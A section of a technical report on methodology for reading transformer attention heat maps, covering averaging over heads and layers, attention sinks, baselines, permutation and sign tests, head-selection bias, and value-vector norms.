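One run has created a strong block in the averaged scores. The mean weight understates what happened in that run, but it limits each run's influence because no weight can exceed 1.

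Adding the same number to all of a query's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, because the softmax divides out the extra factor. Two runs can therefore have identical attention but very different raw scores, and a raw score map can have bright and dark stripes that don't reflect differences in attention. Subtracting each query's mean score over all token types removes these stripes. Within a query, a difference of one point between two keys still means that a copy of one gets $e$, or about 2.7, times the weight of a copy of the other.

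### Averaging over heads

Averaging can hide a block when two heads have opposite patterns. Suppose again that half of the context shares the query's cluster. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on that cluster and the other puts 0.1 there, their mean is 0.5, the same as for flat attention, so the averaged map shows no block. The network can still use both patterns, since each head has its own value matrix and can pass on different information. Averaging can also create a block that most heads lack. If one head puts all its weight on the cluster and seven heads are flat, the mean is 0.56, and the map shows a faint block that comes from only one of the eight heads.

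Nozawa and colleagues measured how much averaging over heads can hide. They trained an image model with two additional objectives that reward attention to particular regions, and compared it with DINOv2. They measured entropy, which on their scale is 1 for uniform attention and falls as attention becomes more concentrated.

| | DINOv2 | With the additional objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each head, then averaged | 0.884 | 0.749 |
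| Entropy of the averaged attention | 0.927 | 0.917 |

The second model's heads are much more concentrated, but they concentrate on different regions and together cover most of the image. Averaging the attention over heads before computing entropy reduces the gap between the models from 0.135 to 0.010. The entropy of an averaged map can never be lower than the average entropy of its heads, so averaging never makes attention look less diffuse by this measure.

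Heads within a pretrained language model also differ considerably. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, averaged the attention map of each of BERT-large's 384 heads over 1,000 samples and sorted the heads into four types. About a quarter had dense attention spread over long distances, and another quarter had a diagonal pattern, with most of the weight on nearby tokens. About 13% focused on special tokens and punctuation, which appears as vertical stripes, and about a third mixed the dense and vertical patterns. A mean over all 384 heads would show a blurred diagonal with stripes, a pattern that only some of the heads have.

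An average across heads would also count every head equally, though the model depends on some more than others. When Guan and colleagues replaced the attention weights in the dense heads with uniform weights, accuracy on a question-answering test fell from 82.9% to 74.7%. When they did the same to the diagonal heads, it fell to 1.3%.

Attention sinks make the weighting still less even. Suppose one head puts 0.90 of its weight on a sink, 0.09 on the query's cluster and 0.01 on the other cluster, while a second head splits its weight evenly between the clusters. Apart from the sink, the clusters are equally frequent. The mean is 0.295 for the query's cluster and 0.255 for the other, a ratio of less than 1.2, although the first head puts nine times as much weight on the query's cluster as on the other. Removing the sink and rescaling each head before averaging gives 0.7 and 0.3. This counts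 both heads equally, which may overstate the first head's importance if its remaining weight hardly affects the output. Reporting the rescaled pattern alongside the weight on the sink shows both how attention is divided between the clusters and how much of it the sink takes.

In *Bits, Not Boxes*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how badly sinks can distort an average. They asked models questions about objects in photographs and checked whether the attention map peaked on the right object. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the mean attention peaked on the top left corner for 89% of the questions. It peaked on the right object for 9.7%, about half as often as a randomly chosen token would land on it.

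Their method takes the ratio between attention under the question and attention under a generic request to describe the image. Within a single head, a sink that adds the same amount to a token's score under both prompts cancels in the logarithm of this ratio, apart from a constant that affects all tokens alike. If sinks differ in strength across heads, averaging the heads before taking the ratio breaks this cancellation. In their tests, however, averaging first lowered the share of correct peaks by only about one percentage point on COCO, a standard set of annotated photographs, and made the overall ranking of tokens slightly worse. Most of the improvement over plain mean attention came from comparing the two prompts.

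### Averaging over layers

A mean over layers weights them all equally, though they may have different functions. Fu and colleagues found that only some layers locate the relevant object and that these layers differ between models. When they weighted the layers equally instead of using their own weights, the share of correct peaks fell by about 7 percentage points on COCO and 10 on a related test. Averaging heads too early caused a much smaller drop.

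Taking the maximum instead of the mean keeps patterns that appear in only one head of one layer. *Image Compression using only Attention based Neural Networks* (2023) compares the two over all heads and layers of the same model. The mean map retained areas that a query attended to throughout the process and clearly showed the region the query encoded. The maximum map included every area the query had attended to at any point and was harder to interpret. The maximum can also mislead a reader looking for clusters, because one head in one layer is enough to produce a block, and with many heads, one may have a block by chance.

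Neither method follows information from layer to layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative by Abnar and Zuidema called attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)}_{\text{raw}} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{(n)} \cdots A^{(2)} A^{(1)}$$

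Rollout can hide a block or create one. Suppose a model has two layers and two equally frequent clusters, and in both layers every token attends only to the other cluster. The plain mean puts no weight on a token's own cluster. Rollout puts half the weight there, because some information stays in place and some crosses over twice, so the clusters appear not to matter. If attention is uniform in both layers instead, the plain mean correctly gives 0.5 for a token's own cluster, but rollout gives 0.625. The extra 0.125 comes entirely from each token's connection to itself. It appears in the map as a bright diagonal, but a summary that counts a token as a member of its own cluster would register it as a block.

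The half-and-half mixture is also a convention. The residual connection can carry much more or much less than half of what reaches the next layer, and rollout ignores the value vectors. It also starts by averaging over heads, which loses information.

### Row order and colour scale

Even when every cell holds the right average, whether a block appears depends on the order of the rows and columns. Numerical order happens to suit the clusters of Jiang and colleagues, because the first bit determines the cluster and so each cluster's numbers sit next to each other. If the last bit determined the cluster instead, the even numbers would form one cluster and the odd numbers the other, and the same attention pattern would appear as a checkerboard with squares one cell wide. In a figure five centimetres across, each square would measure 0.2 millimetres, and most readers would see a uniform grey.

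Sorting the rows and columns by cluster restores the blocks without changing any number. Sorting by the weights is riskier because there are about $3 \times 10^{75}$ ways to divide 256 tokens into two equal groups, and some of them will show a contrast even in noise. If no grouping is available in advance, the researcher can choose the order on one set of contexts and draw the map from another. A contrast caused by noise in the first set won't recur in the second, although a real frequency effect will appear in both.

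The choice of colour scale gives a similar freedom. *VisQA* uses a fixed scale from 0, in beige, to 1, in brown. This makes different maps comparable and works well if a few tokens receive much of the weight, but with 256 tokens it would make nearly everything beige. If a head in the two-cluster task gave each same-cluster token three times the weight of any other, the weights would be about 0.0047 and 0.0016, which no reader could tell apart on this scale.

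Scaling the colours to the map's lowest and highest values makes small differences visible, but one extreme cell can then change how all the others look. In a summed map for a flat head, the diagonal would be brightest, because the query always attends to at least one copy of its own type. The average same-cluster cell would reach only a third of the diagonal's value, and the average cell outside the cluster about a ninth. An attention sink would compress the remaining colours much more.

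Fu and colleagues colour each map by percentile, so a cell's shade shows its rank within the image. This prevents a sink from washing out the map and suits their purpose of showing where attention is highest. But ranks discard the size of the differences. A block in which every weight is 0.1% higher than the rest would look the same as one in which every weight is a hundred times higher.

For a claim about selection, the natural midpoint of the color scale is flat attention, where every position in the context gets equal weight. If each cell holds the weight per occurrence multiplied by the context length, flat attention gives 1 everywhere. A logarithmic scale centered on 1 then shows a doubling and a halving as equally strong departures. Maps from different runs, or from before and after training, need the same scale, with its limits printed beside it.

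### What to report with an averaged map

The most useful addition to a map is one number per run and head for the contrast it is supposed to show. Enrichment is a convenient choice. For a context of $L$ tokens, of which $n_C$ belong to the query's cluster $C$, it is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l \in C} a_l}{n_C / L}$$

Flat attention gives $E = 1$ however frequent the cluster is, but the maximum $E$ depends on that frequency. In the two-cluster task at $\omega = 0.5$, a head with all its weight on the right cluster would reach only about 1.33, because that cluster already contains three quarters of the tokens. Here, even an enrichment of 1.2 means that 90% of the weight is in the cluster and that an average token in it gets three times the weight of one outside. A paper should therefore report the maximum, or the ratio per token, along with the enrichment.

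A head that attended only to copies of the query token would reach the maximum enrichment while giving no weight to the other 127 members of the cluster. Excluding these copies from both the attention weights and the token counts shows whether the enrichment extends to the rest of the cluster.

A researcher who presents a map should state whether its cells hold scores or weights, and whether repeated tokens were added up or averaged. They should also give the number of contexts, runs, heads and layers that went into each cell, and the order in which they combined them. For ten runs of a one-head model, a small plot with ten dots can show the contrast. For a model with hundreds of heads, they should plot every head for each run, since one strong head can produce the same mean as a weak preference in every head.

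The spread has to be measured across the units that the claim is about. If the claim is that training produces selection, those units are runs. If each of the ten runs in the mixture example supplied 1,024 contexts, treating all 10,240 as independent would shrink the standard error from 0.06 to about 0.002, even though the experiment has only ten trained networks, seven of which have no preference for the cluster.

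## Controls: training, position, frequency and chance

A correctly averaged map can still have a block for reasons unrelated to the task. A control can test each of these alternative explanations, but every control leaves some questions unanswered.

| Rival explanation of the block | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network has it before it learns anything | Map of the same network before training | Which property of the data produced the change |
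| A sink distorts the averages | Rescale without the sink, or subtract a baseline | Whether the remaining weight matters |
| Cluster members sit where the head likes to attend | Expected weight from position alone | Content that always coincides with position |
| Cluster members are more frequent | Enrichment or weight per occurrence | Other differences between the groups |
| Any grouping of the tokens would show some contrast | Shuffled cluster labels | Whether another run would show it |
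| One run was lucky | Contrast in each of several runs | Whether the effect is large |
| The researcher picked the best of many heads | Same choice repeated on shuffled labels | Whether the model uses the head |

### The network before training

Before training, the key and query matrices usually contain small random numbers, so all scores are close to zero and each of the $n$ tokens that a query can attend to gets a weight near $1/n$. With 256 tokens, this is about 0.004. The map is almost uniform, and its faint noise should not follow the task's clusters. Any clear block comes from the way the researcher made the map. For example, in latent concept association, a summed map of an untrained model would already show the 3:1 frequency block.

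In language models with a mask, the number of visible tokens grows along the text. The first query sees one token and the tenth sees ten. Over 256 queries, the first token of an untrained model therefore receives an average weight of

$$\frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\frac{1}{i} \approx 0.024$$

This is six times 1/256, although the head has no preference for that token. Comparing each weight with $1/n$ for its own query removes the apparent preference.

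Untrained networks take almost no compute to create, so a researcher can make a thousand of them and measure the contrast between same-cluster and other-cluster attention weights in each. This shows how large a contrast random initialization can produce. The most direct comparison for each trained network is with its own starting point.

A difference between the trained and untrained networks' maps shows that training changed the attention, but not which property of the data was responsible. Training a second network on the same contexts, with the answers shuffled among them, can help narrow this down. The same tokens still occur together, but they no longer carry information about the answer. If the block appears again, relevance to the answer wasn't needed to produce it.

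Maps saved during training show when an attention pattern forms. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained transformers on sequences in which the last token is correlated with one earlier token, and the correct output is a function of the token after that earlier one. At first the loss stayed flat, and measures of the attention pattern that solves the task stayed close to their random baselines. When the loss dropped sharply, the measures rose to nearly 1. A block that forms just as the model learns the task is better evidence than a block in the finished model, although neither change necessarily causes the other.

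Timing during training can also distinguish a task pattern from an attention sink. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) followed three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Their induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, formed within the first 0.3–2.1% of training. The heads that attend to the first token formed later.

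Some papers use "untrained" for something other than a random network. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019), a model had to work out how one party in a sentence felt about another, and crowd workers judged whether its attention maps were sensible explanations of its decisions. In about 700 evaluations, they rated "non-trained" attention sensible 87.9% of the time and "trained" attention 93.3% of the time.

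Both models had learned the task, so those numbers don't show that a random network can produce convincing maps, and the study has no figure for a network at random initialisation. Each model was an LSTM, an older type of network, with an attention step added. "Non-trained" meant only that nobody had trained the attention to match the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. The 87.9% is therefore a baseline for attention without human guidance. The workers saw only sentences that both models had classified correctly with reasonable confidence.

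The study is more useful as a warning about judging maps by eye. Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. They then measured the share of attention weight on words ranked above it, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking. The attention that workers found sensible 93.3% of the time scored 0.688, worse than random. On a second dataset, where annotators had marked shorter phrases, the same training reduced the figure from 0.78 to 0.10 for correct predictions. The crowd workers didn't judge those maps.

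### Attention sinks

The attention weights for each query always sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when every token is irrelevant. If all the tokens get a score of −10, for example, the softmax gives them equal weights that still sum to one. Trained language models often put this surplus weight on the first token instead.

Sinks of this kind are very common. In Pythia 410M and the billion-parameter models that Xu tested, at least 70% of heads counted as first-token heads, meaning that the first token was their strongest target and received at least 30 times the baseline weight. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, instead averaged each head's weight on the first token over all queries from the seventeenth token onwards, and counted a layer as having a sink if this average exceeded 0.3 in at least half of its heads. In Qwen3, ten prompts first met this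 condition at layer 3 and forty at layer 7. An average over those fifty prompts at layer 5 could therefore mix prompts that already have a sink with prompts that don't.

Jiang and colleagues' model has no information about position, so its first token can't become an attention sink by being first. A token type could still become a sink if its key scored highly with every query. That token type would appear as a stripe in the map, and if it belonged to a cluster, it would raise that cluster's average attention for all queries.

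The simplest correction is to remove the sink from the map and rescale the other weights so that they sum to one again:

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_{\text{sink}}}$$

Removing the sink token and rescaling the remaining weights leaves their ratios unchanged, but it can make a very small amount of attention look important. Suppose a head puts 0.98 of its weight on the sink, 0.013 on the query's cluster and 0.007 on the other cluster. After rescaling, the clusters have 0.65 and 0.35, which looks like a firm preference, but together they received only 2% of the head's original weight.

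Removing the sink from the input, rather than from the map, is a different experiment because the model then computes new attention. In *CAR*, which doesn't concern latent concept association, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed about 90% of the image tokens from the input of a vision-language model. In the middle layers, the share of attention that the text tokens gave to the image fell to between 51% and 64% of its previous value, even when the removed tokens were random. This happened because the softmax redistributed the weight among fewer tokens, not because the text had become more relevant.

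Researchers who study images often rescale attention over the image tokens alone. *Where-OPD* (Sirko-Galouchenko, Wysoczańska and colleagues, 2026) does this to measure how strongly models attend to the objects in a question. The method removes sinks in the text but keeps any sink inside the image, such as the corner where most of the peaks fell in Fu and colleagues' experiments. It also discards the total attention on the image, so a model that gives the image half of its attention and one that gives it a twentieth can have identical rescaled maps.

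### Subtracting a baseline

Subtracting average attention avoids the need to decide which tokens are sinks. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked models to search a photograph for an object, such as a bottle. For each head, Zhang took the attention from the word "bottle" to each image patch and subtracted the average attention that patch received from the rest of the prompt. This largely cancels the attention to patches that draw weight from every word. It did not fully correct two corners of the image, so Zhang set them to zero, which would also erase any attention to a bottle in those corners.

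Zhang also replaced negative differences with zero. This creates a bias, because noise no longer averages out. If a difference is pure noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, its average after this step is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, X)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

Removing negative values before the final average makes noisier cells look brighter. In a map over token types, a pair with a quarter as many observations has about twice the noise, so the rarest pairs would look brightest even if the head had no preference. Keeping the negative values until after the final average prevents this.

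Another option is to subtract the attention under a neutral prompt, such as a request to describe the photograph. A really neutral prompt is hard to find. Suppose the main object gets a weight of 0.30 when the question is about it and 0.25 when the model describes the scene. Subtraction leaves 0.05, which discards five sixths of the attention to the right object. A background patch that rises from 0.02 under the neutral prompt to 0.06 under the question would have almost the same difference, 0.04. The ratio, which Fu and colleagues used, would be 1.2 for the object and 3 for the patch, so the choice between a difference and a ratio can decide which region appears selected.

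A map over token types has no prompt to subtract, but it offers a cleaner version of the same idea. Let $\bar s_{12}$ be the mean score for queries in cluster 1 and keys in cluster 2, and define the other three means in the same way. The contrast is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar s_{11} - \bar s_{12}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar s_{22} - \bar s_{21}\big)$$

If a token in cluster 1 gets the same score bonus from every query, the bonus raises $\bar s_{11}$ and $\bar s_{21}$ equally and drops out of $D$. A constant that shifts all the scores of one query also drops out, which leaves the preference of queries for their own cluster. The cancellation is exact only for scores, not for attention weights, because a sink also reduces the weights of all the other tokens. It also requires queries from both clusters, because in a map with queries from cluster 1 alone, a sink in that cluster looks exactly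 like selection.

### Matching by position

In ordinary text, related tokens tend to be close together, and many heads favour nearby tokens. A position-matched baseline asks how much weight the cluster would get if the head responded only to distance. Let $b(d)$ be the head's average weight on tokens at distance $d$ from the query. For a query at position $i$, the comparison is

$$P = \frac{\sum_{l \in C} a_l}{\sum_{l \in C} b(i-l)}$$

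Suppose a head gives the four preceding tokens weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from nearest to farthest, regardless of what the tokens are. If the two nearest tokens belong to the query's cluster, the cluster has half of the tokens but gets 0.7 of the weight, an enrichment of 1.4. The weight expected from position is also 0.7, so $P$ is 1 and position accounts for the apparent preference.

If researchers estimate the baseline $b(d)$ from texts in which nearby tokens usually belong to the query's cluster, it already includes any preference for the cluster and can hide a real effect. Estimating it from tokens outside the cluster at the same distances is better. If there are no such tokens because cluster members always occupy the same places, the researcher can't separate position from content without changing the order of the tokens, and a model trained on normal text may process the reordered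 text in unusual ways.

For images, the equivalent control compares the attention to a patch with the attention to the patch at the same location in other images. This would control for the central concentration that Nozawa and colleagues found, since a head that always attends to the centre would do so in the other images too.

Latent concept association needs no such baseline because the clues come in random order. The one exception is the last token, which always belongs to the query's cluster, but it gets only 1/256 of the weight under flat attention.

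### Enrichment and selectivity

Enrichment corrects for how often a group occurs in a context. Sirko-Galouchenko and colleagues apply it to images, using a region's area instead of its token count. Their figures mark a region with a tick if its share of the attention is at least twice its share of the image's area.

Xu works with a related measure called selectivity, which compares the attention to a few target positions with an even spread over all the others. For a context of $T$ tokens with $k$ targets, the formula is

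$$\text{sel} = \frac{\text{attention to the targets}}{1/(T-k)}$$

The thresholds depend on the purpose:

| Selectivity | What Xu uses it for |
|---|---|
| 2 | Keeping a head for closer study |
| 30 | Assigning a head to a type, such as first-token or induction |
| 50 | Counting a head as part of the induction circuit |
| 100 | Counting a head as part of the previous-token circuit |

The reported values are inconsistent with the published formula. Attention can't exceed 1, so with one target in a context of 256 tokens, selectivity can't exceed 255. Yet Xu reports that some previous-token heads reach between one million and ten million. Such values are possible if the denominator is the average weight that the head gives to the other positions, which can be tiny. The two versions differ little when selectivity is low. A selectivity of 50 means that the target gets about 20% of the weight under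 the published formula and about 16% with the alternative denominator. At high selectivity the two versions are not comparable, so a paper that reports a ratio needs to state its denominator exactly.

Xu chose the selectivity threshold of 50 on one model, Pythia 410M, and later checked it on three others. In those three, the heads above the threshold accounted for 94% to 100% of the effect that Xu obtained by removing induction heads. To find out what chance would produce, Xu also measured selectivity for 500 randomly chosen target positions in each model. The 99th percentile was below 2 in every model, so a selectivity of 50 is far above what chance produced. For the real induction target, 4.7% to 27.3% of heads exceeded this 99th percentile, depending on the model.

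None of these thresholds would make sense for the two-cluster task of Jiang and colleagues. Enrichment can't rise above 1.33 there, so even perfect selection would miss a threshold of 2. A measure without this ceiling is the ratio between the average weight of a token inside the cluster and that of a token outside it. If $f$ is the cluster's share of the context and $E$ is its enrichment, the ratio is

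$$r = \frac{E\,(1-f)}{1 - fE}$$

With $f = 0.75$, a head that gives each same-cluster token twice the weight of any other token has an enrichment of only 1.14. If the cluster made up 1% of the context, the same weighting would give an enrichment of 1.98. Enrichments therefore aren't comparable across tasks with different cluster frequencies, but values of $r$ are.

Both measures correct for how many copies of a token a context contains, but neither rules out that a head prefers tokens that are frequent in the training data as a whole. The transformer trained on film and business reviews, for example, gave frequent tokens higher scores. If one cluster consists of common words and the other of rare ones, the researcher should compare words of similar frequency. This is unnecessary for latent concept association because every token is equally common over the whole dataset.

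### Shuffling the cluster labels

Any division of the tokens into two groups will show some contrast, even in a random map. A permutation test compares the contrast for the real clusters with the contrasts for arbitrary ones:

1. Compute the contrast $D$ with the true cluster labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the tokens, keeping the cluster sizes the same, and compute the contrast again.
3. Repeat this $B$ times and count how often a shuffled contrast is at least as large as the real one.

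The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{D_{\text{shuffled}} \ge D\}}{B + 1}$$

With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,000. The number of different groupings also limits how small the p-value can be. The four tokens "wolf", "fox", "bus" and "van" can form two pairs in only three ways, so no map of these four could give a p-value below 1/3. Eight tokens can form two groups of four in 35 ways, which is just enough for a p-value below 0.05.

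A shuffle used to test for chance has to keep each token's entire row and column together. Suppose a head favours only copies of the query token, so the diagonal of the map is bright. Each diagonal cell pairs a token with itself, so it counts as same-cluster under any labels and raises the shuffled contrasts as much as the real one. If the researcher shuffles individual cells instead, the bright cells scatter across the map and the shuffled contrasts are too small. The researcher can then mistake a bright diagonal for a significant block.

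In *VAttnPO*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to images. They recorded where a vision-language model attended when they fed it the correct answer to a question, and used this as a reference for its attention while it wrote its own answers. On average, attention was further from the reference during wrong answers than during right ones. They then randomly shuffled the reference's patches, keeping the weights but changing their positions. The difference between right and wrong answers almost vanished, so it had depended on where the reference weight was and not just on how concentrated it was.

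Shuffling the patches doesn't rule out position as the explanation, however, because it also moves any attention sinks and destroys a general tendency to attend to the centre. The result would be the same if the maps for right answers merely shared more of these positional patterns with the reference. Using the reference map from a different image would preserve the patterns and remove only the connection to the content.

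Shuffling the cluster labels does not control for frequency either. If the map sums attention over occurrences, a flat head, which attends equally to every token, would give a tiny p-value, because nearly all shuffled clusters have much less contrast than the true ones. The test therefore has to use scores or weights per occurrence.

A head that favours similar tokens in general would also easily beat random groupings. In latent concept association, the researcher can rule this out by comparing the eight groupings, one for each bit. If the head treated all bits alike, the first bit's grouping would have the largest contrast in one run out of eight on average. The probability of it having the largest contrast in all of ten independent runs would be $1/8^{10}$, or about one in a billion.

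### Why the run is the unit

The main map of Jiang and colleagues has 65,536 cells, and a standard test that treated them as separate observations would find almost any contrast significant. But cells in the same row share a query vector, cells in the same column share a key vector, and the weights in each context have to sum to one. In this model, the connection is even tighter. If $\delta$ is the average embedding of cluster 1 minus the average embedding of cluster 2, the contrast over all pairs of token types is exactly

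$$D = \frac{\delta^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, \delta}{2\sqrt{d_a}}$$

where $d_a$ is the number of entries in a key. The block comes down to one vector and the product of two matrices. A different random start changes all of them at once, so the entire map provides one observation of what training does.

A permutation test on one network can show that its attention map follows the clusters, but not that another training run would produce the same result. Zheng and colleagues had 1,429 responses to 200 inputs. Responses to the same input share an image and a question, so the researchers averaged within each input and resampled whole inputs to calculate confidence intervals. This supports a conclusion about how that model behaves on other inputs.

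For a claim about training, a sign test over ten runs is the simplest option. If training had no tendency to favour the clusters, each contrast would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the probability of ten positive ones would be

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.001$$

The p-value of 1/1024 for ten positive runs out of ten is one-sided, so it applies only if the researcher predicted a positive contrast in advance. Otherwise it doubles to 1/512. The one-sided p-value is 11/1024, or about 0.011, for nine positive runs out of ten, and 0.055 for eight. A one-sided test needs at least five runs to get below 0.05.

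The test requires a contrast that is zero when there is no selection. In a summed map, the frequency effect alone would make all ten contrasts positive, and the p-value would still be 1/1024. Enrichment is 1 when there is no selection, so the researcher has to count the runs above 1. The researcher can also subtract each network's contrast before training from its contrast after training and count how many runs increased.

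A sign test ignores effect size, so ten enrichments of 1.001 give the same p-value as ten of 1.3. It can also miss a strong effect that occurs in only some runs. If three of ten networks learn to select and the other seven contrasts are positive or negative at random, the chance of at least nine positive contrasts is only about 6%.

This test requires a separate contrast from each model. Jiang and colleagues could run it on the ten models behind their appendix maps, but the maps show only the average across those models.

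### Picking the best head or layer

Models with many heads offer many chances to find a block. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. If none of them had any real preference and each had a 5% chance of passing a test, about seven would pass on average, and at least one would pass with probability $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or 99.9%. Readers can't see this from a figure that shows only the best head.

Several runs don't solve the problem if the researcher picks the best head in each. Take a model with eight heads whose contrasts are independent and purely random. The largest of the eight is positive unless all eight are negative, which happens once in 256 cases. In ten runs, the best heads will all have positive contrasts with a probability of

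$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.96$$

The sign test then returns its most impressive value, 1/1024, 96% of the time for networks that have learned nothing about the clusters.

One remedy is to choose layers using separate data. Zhang selected the layers whose attention best matched human eye movements on 54 images, then left those images out of the main analysis of 4,887. Sirko-Galouchenko and colleagues chose the layer for their attention maps using 158 computer-generated scenes. In seven of the eight layers they measured, the original Qwen3.5-4B gave the objects in question less than their fair share of attention, with enrichments from 0.27 to 0.94. The layer they chose was the only exception, at 1.15, so a reader who saw only that layer would think the model slightly favoured the right objects.

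Their comparison with the retrained model doesn't depend on this choice of layer, because they also report all eight layers. The retrained model had higher enrichment in every one, with a peak of 5.79. A small table of all layers or heads lets readers see whether the chosen one is typical.

Fresh data can also show that an earlier estimate was less certain than it seemed. Yang and Song found that the internal state of Qwen3 helped predict whether a sink would form exactly two layers later. When they excluded 128 prompts that they had examined in an earlier check, the estimate on the remaining 372 was still positive, but its confidence interval included zero, and they did not claim a fixed effect size.

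New contexts don't remove all of the selection bias, though. A head's random starting matrices can give it a slight preference for one cluster in every context, so a head picked for this preference on one half of the data will also show it on the other half. The permutation test therefore has to repeat the selection. For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher computes every head's contrast and keeps only the largest. The largest contrast under the true labels then has to exceed the largest contrasts under the shuffled ones.

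Trained heads can also be compared with the best heads of untrained networks, but this is a more lenient test than shuffling the cluster labels within the trained network. Training often makes attention more concentrated in general, which enlarges accidental contrasts as well as real ones. Shuffling the labels changes only which tokens count as a cluster, so attention stays equally concentrated.

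## From attention weight to output: values and rival solutions

Attention weights alone don't determine how much each token contributes to the output, because value vectors differ in length. This is true even when a map has passed every control, with blocks that follow the task's clusters, appear only after training, and recur across runs. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output, while a weight of 0.2 on a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. The map shows three times as much attention on the first token, although the second contributes more than six times as much.

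### Measuring the weighted vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a simple remedy, which they call norm-based analysis. They write the output of a head as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

where $W^O$ is the matrix that carries the head's result back into the token's main vector. So $f(x)$ is the value vector after this last step. Instead of the weight $a_{ij}$, they plot the length of the weighted vector, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$.

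They tried this on the 144 heads of BERT-base with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The new map would match the old one if all the vectors $f(x)$ in a head had the same length, but their lengths vary. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, and in the head with the widest spread, the lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66.

The difference matters most for attention sinks. BERT's heads put much of their weight on special marker tokens, full stops and commas, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little to the output. The separator token's vector was usually short when its weight was large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker that opens each text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has no relevant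 information to collect from other tokens.

BERT also discounts common words, which a heat map of attention weights can't show. The more frequent a word was in the training data, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), but the attention weights were almost uncorrelated with frequency (0.06).

A model could also favour one cluster over another through the lengths of their value vectors. If one cluster's value vectors are three times as long as another's, equal attention weights give it three times the contribution. Likewise, a block of high attention weights can contribute very little to the output if its tokens have short value vectors.

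Length isn't the whole story, though, because it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector that raises every candidate answer equally changes nothing. What matters in the end is how far a token raises one answer above another. In the one-layer model of Jiang and colleagues, this has an exact formula. The position $l$ adds

$$c_l(y) = a_l\; W_E(y)^T\, W_V\, W_E(t_l)$$

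to the logit of the candidate $y$, and the sum over all positions is the whole logit. A map of $c_l$ for the right answer, minus the same quantity for a rival, would show which tokens decided between them. In a deeper model, later layers also process the head's output, so a formula of this kind captures only its direct effect.

### Mixed tokens in deeper layers

In deeper models, tokens mix from layer to layer, so a map can highlight the wrong token. Suppose that after one layer the vector at the position of "bus" is 40% "bus" and 60% "wolf", while the vector at the position of "wolf" is still 100% "wolf". In the second layer, "fox" puts a weight of 0.8 on the position of "bus" and 0.2 on the position of "wolf". The map shows a strong preference for "bus", but if the value matrix treats both kinds of content alike, the information that arrives is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68 "wolf" and 0.32 "bus".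 If "wolf" and "fox" are in one cluster and "bus" is in another, the map shows "fox" attending mostly to the other cluster, while most of the information it receives comes from its own.

The same thing happens to queries. Kobayashi and colleagues give an example from a network that translates German into English. At the position of the English word "a", the earlier layers attended to "ein" ("a"), while the later layers attended to "Schüler", which means "student", the next word the network had to produce. The row is still labelled "a", but in those later layers the position no longer represents that word.

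### A value matrix that does the selecting

The model of Jiang and colleagues has one layer, so its tokens don't mix. However, its value matrix can do what the heat map seems to show attention doing. Their Theorem 1 covers only the basic task, where flat attention is enough. Flat attention is also enough for the clustered task, at least if there are four or more bits, even though a quarter of the context comes from the wrong half of the vocabulary. The argument that follows is new to this report and adapts the proof of their theorem.

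One construction keeps the embeddings orthonormal, sets all attention scores to zero, and takes the value matrix from the paper's equation 5.1. That equation links each candidate answer to the tokens that differ from it by one bit and can serve as clues to it. In the two-cluster task, the neighbour with a different first bit can't be a clue, so each candidate is linked only to the other $m-1$ neighbours, all in its own cluster.

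A token in the context now adds $1/L$ to the logits of $m-1$ candidates in its own cluster and nothing to any other candidate. Tokens from the wrong cluster can therefore raise only the logits of answers from that cluster. Because these tokens are uniform noise, they spread the increase evenly, and none of those answers gets a large logit.

To check that the right answer wins, write $q = e^{-1/\beta}$ and let $Z = (1+q)^{m-1} - 1$ be the constant that makes the clue probabilities sum to one. Leaving aside the last position, the average logit of the right answer is

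$$\omega\,\frac{(m-1)\,q}{Z} + (1-\omega)\,\frac{m-1}{2^m}$$

The second term is the contribution of noise. Every candidate in either cluster has the same term, because every candidate has $m-1$ neighbours, so it cancels in any comparison. A candidate in the wrong cluster has nothing else. A candidate in the right cluster that is $d$ bits away from the answer has $d$ neighbours closer to the answer than itself and $m-1-d$ further away. For $d \ge 2$, the clues therefore give it

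$$\omega\,\frac{d\,q^{\,d-1} + (m-1-d)\,q^{\,d+1}}{Z}$$

For $d = 1$, the first part disappears, since the only closer neighbour is the answer itself, which is never a clue. The lead over a candidate two bits away is

$$\omega\,\frac{(m-3)(q-q^3)}{Z}$$

which is positive if $m$ is at least 4 and the context has any signal at all. The leads over all other candidates are positive too. In a long enough context, the actual shares come as close to these averages as one likes, so the error rate falls towards zero.

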